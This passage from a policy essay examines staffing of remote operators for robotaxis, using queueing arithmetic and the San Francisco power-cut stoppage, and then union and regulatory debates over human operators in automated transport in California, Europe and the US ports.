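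Fifty agents would not be enough, because requests arrive irregularly and time lost in a quiet minute is no help in a busy one. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out how much spare staff such a system needs in the early twentieth century, for telephone exchanges. In what is now called the Erlang C formula, *a* is the average number of agents the requests keep busy (here 50) and *c* is the number on duty. The chance that a request has to wait is

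*P* = *X* ÷ (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*)

and *S* is the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. The average wait is *P* × *t* ÷ (*c* − *a*), where *t* is the time an agent needs per request.

| Agents on duty | Vehicles per operator | Time each agent is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 59 | 98% | 84% | 50 seconds |
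| 55 | 55 | 91% | 38% | 5 seconds |
| 60 | 50 | 83% | 12% | 0.7 seconds |
| 70 | 43 | 71% | 0.5% | Under 0.1 seconds |

With 70 agents, almost nobody waits. Removing ten would add less than a second to the average wait, but removing nine more would add most of a minute. The formula also doesn't account for fatigue. By Cummings and Guerlain's threshold of about 70% busy time, 70 agents is already close to the minimum.

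If requests double to 100 a minute, 70 agents can't keep up, and the backlog grows by 30 requests a minute. In Erlang's model it never stops growing. But a real fleet is finite, and a car already waiting sends no new requests, so the queue would eventually level off at about 830 cars, each waiting about 12 minutes. Stopping the backlog takes more than 100 agents, and restoring the original level of service takes about 128.

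That is fewer than twice 70, because a large pool needs proportionally less spare staff than a small one. A start-up with 30 vehicles and the same request rate would need two operators, or one for every 15 vehicles, and one request in ten would still have to wait. A single required ratio would therefore be hardest on large fleets, which need the fewest operators per vehicle, and might still leave small fleets with too few.

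### Published staffing models

Researchers have applied queueing models to remote operation for several years. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven trucks. In one scenario, 125 remote drivers replaced 250 drivers in cabs. With a slightly larger remote team, six for every ten vehicles, the labour saving was 40%. A company can use the simulation to find the smallest team that keeps the queue within a limit it chooses. The team could be smaller if remote driving started at 8:00 instead of midnight or 5:00, so staffing depends on the timetable as well as the technology. Even so, two vehicles per operator is far fewer than 43. Remote driving occupies an operator for as long as the truck is moving, while remote advice takes much less time.

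In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied a system in which a car requests advice before it reaches a difficulty. Computers simulate several things that might happen next and send each one to a different operator, so that an instruction is ready for whichever occurs. Each request therefore creates a batch of tasks that arrive together. They calculated the probability that these batches would exceed the available staff, and used it to work out how many operators were needed. They concluded that remote support was already substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

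Their batches come from a single car, but they note that large batches also occur in disasters, and the same effect appears when requests from many cars arrive at once. If the 3,000 requests an hour in the earlier example came in groups of ten, because ten cars met the same obstacle together, the average workload would still be 50 agents. But the typical deviation from that average would grow from about 7 agents to about 17, and the chance of needing more than 70 agents at a given moment would rise from 0.3% to roughly 11%. Keeping the original safety margin would take about 97 agents.

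Erlang's formula assumes that cars request help independently of one another. That may be roughly true when the cause is a badly parked van, but not when a flood, marathon, network failure or power cut affects every car in the area.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

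The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator a fuller account in January. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

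Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The regulator defines this category as stops from which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo pointed out that the count probably includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Even if all of these stops happened at dark signals, the cars crossed more than four signals for each long stop. The software handled most junctions, but the cases that needed a person still overwhelmed the people responding to them.

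The city's account adds the consequences. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a hearing in March 2026, lists at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. At least three directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials also complained that Waymo had been slow to answer their own calls, taking almost an hour in one case. (The summary says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars, since only 829 were in the area.)

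A rough calculation shows why extra staff alone would not have solved this. If all 829 cars had sent requests at once, and all 70 agents had worked only on those requests at one minute each, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes. Answering every car within a minute would have taken 829 agents, the same one-to-one ratio as a taxi company with a driver in each car.

Staffing was only part of the problem. In his analysis for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith noted from photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that someone may have to free particular cars first. An agent who takes requests one at a time from a pool, without seeing the whole street, would have difficulty doing that. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timing supports his view, since nearly an hour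 passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service. A manager with authority over the fleet could have acted sooner without answering any of the cars' requests.

Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests, and an alert warns the company when requests about dead traffic signals jump. These changes are sensible for the next power cut, but they will help less if something nobody has foreseen makes many cars send requests at once.

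Cars need fewer people to oversee them if they wait for help somewhere harmless. During a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, the emergency systems of several robotaxis run by the Chinese company Pony.ai pulled them over to the side of the road. A remote operator told Wong that she spent several hours checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers. She was extremely busy, but because the cars were at the roadside, a passenger could wait ten minutes for her call without the car blocking emergency vehicles.

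### Do higher ratios slow the response?

No published data compare response times at different numbers of vehicles per operator. The San Francisco case shows that a response can collapse when demand jumps, but it doesn't show that 43 vehicles per operator is too many on an ordinary day. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how many vehicles it had per operator, how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

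Having few cars per remote officer doesn't prevent mass stoppages either. Caixin Global (2026) reports that nearly 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and that regulators then tightened their rules. If Apollo Go had one remote officer for every three cars, as the national guidelines specify, that staffing did not prevent the stoppage.

California's regulators have asked about procedures rather than staffing levels or response times. When Waymo applied to expand its service in 2026, San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the power cut and the risk that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ruled that these were not valid grounds for protest, because road safety is a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. But they asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and it described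 its incident teams and how it communicates with passengers. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion on 14 August. The commission's criteria require a "timely and complete response" to passengers who call for help, but set no time limit or minimum number of staff on duty.

### The industry's reply

Companies argue that a high ratio of cars to operators is a sign of good automation. In letters to Senator Markey released by his office (2026), Waymo wrote that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that it expected this to continue and would adjust its staffing accordingly. Human Progress, writing from outside the company, also argues that 70 people could not cover 3,000 cars unless the cars handled nearly everything themselves. Pony.ai's operators say its cars used to stop behind vehicles parked at the roadside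 and wait for guidance, but now usually drive round them. The operators now spend much of their time helping passengers instead, such as one who was frightened by a normal U-turn.

This is largely right. In the queue example, halving the request rate has the same effect on the agents' workload as halving the fleet, so a ratio that would be unsafe for one company can be manageable for another. This is also a reason against a fixed cap like China's, under which a company pays $10 per vehicle-hour at the illustrative wage even if its cars almost never request help.

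But a car may also ask less often because its software has become more confident but not more accurate. If the Waymo cars that drove between the cones in 2026 had not asked for help, they would have lowered the company's requests per mile. A falling request rate is an improvement only if the mistakes made without asking also fall, and outsiders would need both figures to judge.

The average number of requests can also fall while surges stay the same size. Suppose better software halves the ordinary workload and the company saves money by halving its staff "accordingly", to 35 agents. Service on a normal day doesn't change, but if a power cut makes 829 cars send requests at once, the agents need about 24 minutes to reach the last car instead of 12.

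A standard for response times during a surge would address this better than a cap on vehicles per operator. A regulator could require a company to show, in a drill, how long its cars wait when several hundred request help at once. The company could meet the target by keeping staff on standby, having cars pull out of traffic before they request help, or running fewer cars, as Zoox says it will when its staff are too busy. Running fewer cars would avoid the wages of standby staff, but the company would lose fares on evenings when many people want a ride.

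## What does the principle protect for workers?

When a company runs a vehicle without a driver, it saves wages that a driver would have earned, so trade unions have a direct interest in what "human in command" means. They and their allies base three different demands on the principle: that a worker stay at the controls, that workers keep authority over the machines they work with, and that workers have a say in whether and how an employer automates.

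Suppose a bus company wants to buy driverless buses. A rule that a worker must stay at the controls would keep a driver on every bus, even if the driver had almost nothing to do. Authority over machines would let depot staff and remote operators stop a bus or refuse to send it out, and would prevent scheduling software from dismissing these workers by itself. A say in automation would require the company to discuss the purchase with its staff before ordering, though it might still run buses with no staff aboard.

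Under the ILO panel's 2019 definition, people take the final decisions affecting work. This gives them authority over those decisions, but it would not protect a bus driver's job if a person decided to abolish it.

### "Human in control" in Europe

In June 2020 the employers' organisations and union confederations that negotiate at EU level signed a framework agreement on digitalisation (European Social Partners, 2020). Under its section on "guaranteeing the human in control principle", human control over machines and AI should be guaranteed in the workplace. The practical part is weaker, because following the principle is only one of several "measures to be considered" when a company deploys AI, and the agreement never defines it. In a dispute over driverless lorries, a haulier could cite the clause to argue that a controller in the office is enough, while a union could cite it to argue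 that the cab needs a driver.

The agreement is more definite about procedure. Employers and workers' representatives are supposed to explore the technology together, map its risks, agree on a strategy, choose measures and review the results, with timely consultation. Employers should pay for training they request because of new technology, or follow the collective agreement. They should also consider redesigning jobs so that people whose tasks disappear can stay. But the process has to respect "employers' prerogatives" in organising work, which probably leaves the decision to automate with the company.

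The signatories gave their national members three years to implement the agreement through their own practices, without an EU law to back it. If a country's members had done nothing after four years, the European organisations would help them work out how to proceed. Wolters Kluwer's *Re*, a legal commentary, welcomed the agreement but objected that it "only offers a process".

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on means to address the impact of automation and digitalisation* (2023) takes a similar approach to transport. It asks transport employers to work closely with workers' representatives on plans for managing the change, invites employers and unions to cover automation in their collective agreements, and asks governments to publicise retraining funds. None of its 22 points calls for a person in the vehicle. The recommendation is not binding, which matters because it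 relies heavily on employers. An earlier study for the Commission found that employers were doing less than unions and public bodies to anticipate the change, and that small firms often did not know what they could do.

The EESC, which brought "human in command" into European policy, had already asked for stronger application of the rules on informing and consulting workers when employers introduce AI and robots, and for a European fund for the transition. It has mostly asked for consultation and funding rather than guaranteed jobs.

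On 8 June 2026, 18 EU governments and the Commission signed a declaration on large cross-border testbeds for autonomous vehicles. The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) complained that it left out workers. ETF's *Autonomous vehicles need transport workers* calls for consultation within companies when they design a project, nationally when governments draft laws, and at European level when new frameworks are proposed. The federation also wants dedicated funding for retraining and for people who lose their jobs. It does not demand a driver in every vehicle, but argues that automated transport will still need people to supervise, clean, charge and recover the vehicles, and that the rules will affect whether those jobs are good or bad. Because the governments had already signed the declaration, any influence ETF has will have to come through the rules for the testbeds.

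The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), the global federation, has gone further. In its undated demands for inland transport, it insists that qualified and experienced people oversee automated processes until those processes can cope with emergencies. It also wants operators to spend enough time in control to keep up their skills. Under a draft ITF position, regulations would require regular periods of human operation. This is close to Bainbridge's argument about fading skills. Regular human operation would be easy to arrange on a tram line, where staff could drive some services by hand, but much harder for a remote assistant whose company never lets her drive a car.

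### California's truck bills

American unions have pressed much harder for a worker at the controls. California has required one on farm tractors since the 1970s, and the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have tried several times to get the same rule for trucks.

In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a human safety driver in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years. The weight threshold was 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), low enough to cover many delivery vans. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reports that the Teamsters sponsored the bill and highway safety advocates backed it. Technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, writing that existing law "provides sufficient authority" to regulate the trucks, according to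 StateScoop.

The legislature sent Newsom a nearly identical bill the following year, and he vetoed that too. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state to prohibit them. His office had offered several rounds of amendments without success. He also called the choice between protecting workers and innovating a "false binary". He may be right about a state's economy, but for the person in the cab the choice is binary, because a truck either needs a driver or doesn't.

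A third bill, AB 33, was narrower, covering autonomous vehicles that deliver goods directly to homes and businesses. The California State Assembly (2025) presented the human operator as someone to watch for malfunctions and intervene in emergencies, whereas the Teamsters (2025) emphasised "middle-class jobs". According to LegiList, the last version would have blocked permits for deliveries without a safety operator until the legislature passed another law to allow them. The Assembly approved the bill, but a senator had it moved to the Senate's inactive file on 9 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB33*). It is now defunct, according to AGORA's *California AB 33 (Autonomous Vehicles 2024)*.

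California then opened its roads to driverless trucks, under rules announced on 28 April in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules require a human at the wheel only for the first stage of testing. Trucking Dive explains that a manufacturer must test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, and prepare a safety case, before it can apply to run them commercially.

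The Teamsters sued California in August over its self-driving truck rules. They called the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs and asked the court to stop the state from enforcing them (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Their legal argument is procedural. They contend that companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trucks, buildings, test drivers and technicians in California, which would make this a major regulation that needs a full economic assessment (Missoula Current). The Teamsters (2026) argue that the state denied the public meaningful input by skipping that assessment. The union is therefore seeking a say in the rules as a way to protect drivers' jobs, and its case depends on driverless trucks bringing large investments to the state. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

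Unions did better in California when they asked for authority over machines. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, including limits on the use of AI to fire, override or monitor workers. He vetoed two that would have protected health care staff. For *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a hospital group, has a hoarse voice and has struggled with software that scores her empathy. The seven bills may have been easier to sign because they do not threaten a company's whole reason for buying the software.

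### Other states and Washington, DC

In 2024, Kentucky's legislature authorised driverless vehicles over the governor's veto, but required a human operator in the heaviest trucks until the end of July 2026. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. The council held a hearing but does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The federal bill on autonomous trucks and buses would require a person aboard only for certain loads.

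In Washington, DC, three union locals representing drivers, service workers and transit staff testified against Bill 26-0684, which would let companies such as Waymo run commercial robotaxis. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, they argued that the bill had too few labour protections and threatened the livelihoods of professional drivers and public transport workers. The revised November version includes provisions on remote operators and links robotaxis to ride-hailing drivers' right to organise. It is not yet law. If it passes in that form, the unions will have gained bargaining power for current drivers and better conditions for remote operators, but they will not have secured a human operator inside the robotaxi.

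Walford also lists seven states, including New York and Illinois, whose legislatures declined to pass similar bills in 2026. Where driverless cars need authorisation, drivers stay behind the wheel for now if no bill passes. The unions were only one influence, as many residents also worried about safety.

### The dockworkers' contract

The contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts gives them protections against automation that the Teamsters could not get through legislation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. The contract, which members ratified in February 2025, runs until September 2030 and raises wages by about 62% over six years. It keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human interaction.

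The union had also wanted to keep out semi-automated equipment, but it had to compromise. In a semi-automated yard, a crane stacks containers by itself, and a remote operator takes over to lower one onto a truck, so one operator can serve several cranes. Employers may install more of this equipment if they also add union jobs. Newspapers reported the guarantee as one worker for each additional crane. That removes much of the labour saving, but the cranes still let the port fit more containers into the same space.

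A strike at the ports stops a large share of American trade within hours, so the dockworkers could bargain over the deployment of automation itself. Truck drivers are scattered among thousands of companies, and many work for themselves. American competition law generally prevents self-employed drivers from negotiating rates together, which helps explain why the Teamsters went to the legislature.

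| Organisation | What it mainly asks for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Teamsters, California | A worker at the controls | Two vetoes, one shelved bill, a lawsuit |
| US East Coast dockworkers | A worker with the machine, and a say in deployment | Binding contract until 2030 |
| California unions' AI bills | Authority over software that manages or overrides workers | Seven of nine signed |
| European Social Partners | Authority, undefined; joint planning | Voluntary national measures |
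| European Commission, 2023 | A say, retraining | Non-binding |
| EESC | A say, a transition fund | Advisory |
| ETF | A say at every stage, transition funding | Governments signed without it |
| International Transport Workers' Federation | A say; qualified operators until machines handle emergencies; limits on remote work abroad | Demands to employers and governments |

### How many jobs are at stake?

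The most detailed European forecast is *Study on exploring the possible employment implications of connected and automated driving* (Smit, Flickenschild and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. It models four scenarios, which differ in how fast automated vehicles spread, whether people own or share them, and whether cities restrict them. The results below are in millions of EU freight jobs and include the effect of growing demand for transport.

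| Scenario | 2020 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast, private, unrestricted | 4.51 | 6.26 | 2.21 |
| 2. Fast, private, restricted | 4.51 | 5.94 | 1.89 |
| 3. Moderate, shared, restricted | 4.51 | 5.61 | 3.26 |
| 4. Slow, shared, restricted | 4.51 | 5.41 | 5.06 |

In scenario 2, Smit and colleagues project that freight would lose up to 58% of its jobs between 2020 and 2050. This figure understates the disruption, because freight companies would first hire 1.4 million more people. Employment would then fall 68% from its 2035 peak, a loss of about four million jobs in fifteen years. But if automation spreads slowly, there would still be more freight jobs in 2050 than in 2020.

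Passenger transport loses far fewer jobs, between 46,000 and 265,000 out of 2.1 million. Losses are highest in scenario 3, because shared automated vehicles compete directly with buses and taxis. These vehicles displace about 900,000 jobs but create 600,000 others, including jobs for stewards who look after passengers. Extra work in building vehicles and infrastructure offsets only part of the losses.

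These scenarios are not predictions, and they assume that automated vehicles will not be widespread before 2035. That timing still looks plausible for Europe, where governments were signing up to testbeds in 2026, but late for the United States, where driverless taxis and trucks are already in service.

American campaigners use larger and simpler numbers. In 2023 the head of the California Labor Federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). In their lawsuit, the Teamsters count about 200,000 employed drivers and a similar number of self-employed ones, which gives the 400,000 reported in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026). This is roughly the number of people whose jobs are exposed, and it predicts job losses only if driverless trucks can replace all of them. The economists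 Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco argued in 2020 that national claims of two or three million lost jobs made the same mistake. They estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs nationwide are the easiest to automate. Their figure is lower because most drivers also load, deliver, inspect and deal with customers. The Commission's recommendation cites an estimate that between 7% and 23% of middle-skilled transport jobs, such as heavy truck driving, are at high risk, depending on the country.

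More than half of Europe's transport workers were over 45 in 2019, according to *Adapting (to) Automation*, a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank. Most of them will have retired before 2050. People who start driving for a living in the next ten years have the most to lose, and they are not yet in a union.

### Is there a shortage of drivers?

The industry replies that driverless trucks will fill jobs that nobody wants. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) lists this as one of the industry's two main arguments, along with the claim that the trucks will save lives. The jobs argument has some support in Europe, where heavy truck drivers have been among the ten occupations with the worst shortages in every EU report since 2017, and bus and tram drivers joined them in 2022.

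ETF blames poor working conditions, weak enforcement and underinvestment, and says technology cannot fix these. Burks and Monaco found in 2019 that the US market for truck drivers worked about as well as the market for other manual jobs, with pay rising when drivers were scarce. Large long-haul carriers constantly lose drivers, but many of those drivers move to another carrier.

The two sides could both be right about different decades. Smit and colleagues expect a shortage of drivers until automated trucks arrive in numbers, and a surplus afterwards. They add that talk of automation may put people off becoming drivers, and the International Transport Workers' Federation has made the same complaint. A 22-year-old who hears that the job will vanish by 2040 has a good reason to train as an electrician instead. That worsens the current driver shortage and makes hauliers keener to automate.

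### What the remote jobs are like

Some drivers could move into control rooms. Smit and colleagues expect "mobility operators" to supervise automated trucks, on board or remotely, and do administrative work as well. The job needs less skill in manoeuvring and more in supervision and IT, and operators would not have to sleep in a cab. People who cannot drive a lorry because of a disability could do it, and it may attract more women.

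But there will be far fewer of these jobs if one agent can serve 43 vehicles, as at Waymo. Pay is hard to assess because companies publish little about it. Smit and colleagues expected higher qualifications to raise incomes, but only for people supervising trucks. Answering short questions about a picture is closer to call-centre work, which companies can teach quickly and move abroad.

Waymo has moved about half of this work to the Philippines. If the agents there earned $5 an hour instead of the illustrative $30, the company would save roughly 37 cents a ride. Bringing those jobs back would therefore cost passengers little compared with putting a driver back in every car, but it would take work from people in the Philippines who may value it highly. The International Transport Workers' Federation wants remote control kept within national areas, or covered by agreements between countries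 that protect pay and conditions. Because the federation has members in both countries, an agreement would suit it better than a ban. The agreement would still have to specify whether advising a car counts as controlling it.

Monitoring is the other worry. An agent who can influence a car may still have little say over her own working day if her employer times her answers. The Commission's recommendation warns that continuous monitoring can raise stress. The International Transport Workers' Federation wants unions to agree on any benchmarks and wants employers barred from using surveillance data to discipline staff. It also reports that since railway signalling went digital, each signaller covers a much larger area and watches many trains at once.

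Drivers who stay in the vehicle could also see their jobs get worse. Smit and colleagues point out that if the law treats time in a self-driving cab as rest, the limits on driving hours may no longer limit the working day. A driver could then spend 15 hours in the cab and still officially count as rested for the difficult part at the end.

### Do safety and job protection coincide?

Unions usually argue that a human operator protects both road users and jobs, which is sometimes true. New truck designs and Waymo's freeway test cars need someone to catch their faults. Rules on hours, breaks, training and staffing levels for remote operators also serve both purposes.

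Protecting a worker's job can also conflict with protecting the worker's safety. An operator with nothing to do for hours can be a poor safeguard, as in Tempe, and a rule that keeps someone in an automated cab keeps that person exposed to crashes. Close to a thousand American truck and delivery drivers died at work in 2023. If driverless trucks improve safety as much as Waymo's taxis do on city streets, delaying them would lead to more deaths, including among drivers.

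Putting a worker in the driver's seat does not guarantee that the worker is in command. In May 2025 Aurora moved an observer into the driver's seat of its driverless trucks because the trucks' manufacturer, Paccar, asked for it. Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety and would not drive, so the job gave the observer no command of the truck. A mandate for human operators could produce thousands of such jobs unless it also specified what the operator must be able to do.

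One way to tell whether a rule is about safety is to look at what would end it. The International Transport Workers' Federation's demand for human oversight lapses once machines can handle emergencies. AB 316 would have run for at least five years, regardless of the trucks' safety record. The dockworkers' ban ends when their contract does. Safety+Health's *California bill would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles* reports that AB 33 exempted deliveries of food for immediate consumption, although carrying food does not make a van safer. (The exemption may have been meant for small delivery robots.) Protecting jobs for their own sake is legitimate, and the dockworkers did so openly. But a job-protection rule that relies on safety arguments becomes harder to defend as soon as the crash data improve.

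### The industry's reply

Companies object that a mandatory operator adds cost without a proven benefit. A truck with sensors and a driver would cost more than one with only a driver. StateScoop described AB 316 as effectively banning autonomous trucks from operating as designed. After the 2024 veto, Jeff Farrah of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association said the state's safety experts could continue evaluating the technology (Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill*).

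Neither side can prove whether having an operator makes driverless trucks safer, because nobody has compared large numbers of them with and without one. California's test mileage is far too low to show anything about fatal crashes, though the testing should expose many lesser faults. The Teamsters can reasonably argue that an 80,000-pound truck should not be presumed safe. That argument better supports a longer stage with trained operators on board, reviewed against published data, than a permanent requirement to have one.

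### A seat or a say

Those who favour consultation and transition support argue that requiring a human in the vehicle protects the wrong thing, because it preserves one task, possibly a dull one, in one state while freight companies expand elsewhere. They add that it does nothing for the remote agent in Manila or the warehouse worker whose pace an algorithm sets. The International Transport Forum recommends subsidies for adult training, better education, early analysis of the effects on workers, and regulation that steers automation towards public goals, with unions and collective bargaining involved. Smit and colleagues propose 22 similar policies.

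Unions reply that consultation can be empty, since an employer may listen and then buy the trucks anyway. The European texts give workers no veto and specify no sum of money, and the dockworkers got their guarantees because they could close the ports. Retraining has a mixed record. A 2012 evaluation of the American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade found that, four years later, participants were earning less than similar people who had not taken part. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman used a better method, comparing workers whose applications had gone to lenient and strict officials, and found that those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

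Results like Hyman's make transition support worth funding, and a levy on driverless trucks could pay for it. At 10 cents a mile, a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year would raise $10,000, about a tenth of what the owner saves on a driver. Over three years, that would give one displaced driver $30,000 for training or living costs. The levy would slow automation slightly, without forcing anyone to sit in a cab to justify a wage.

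Such a fund could also reach self-employed drivers, who have no employer to consult them. They make up about half of the drivers the Teamsters count in California.
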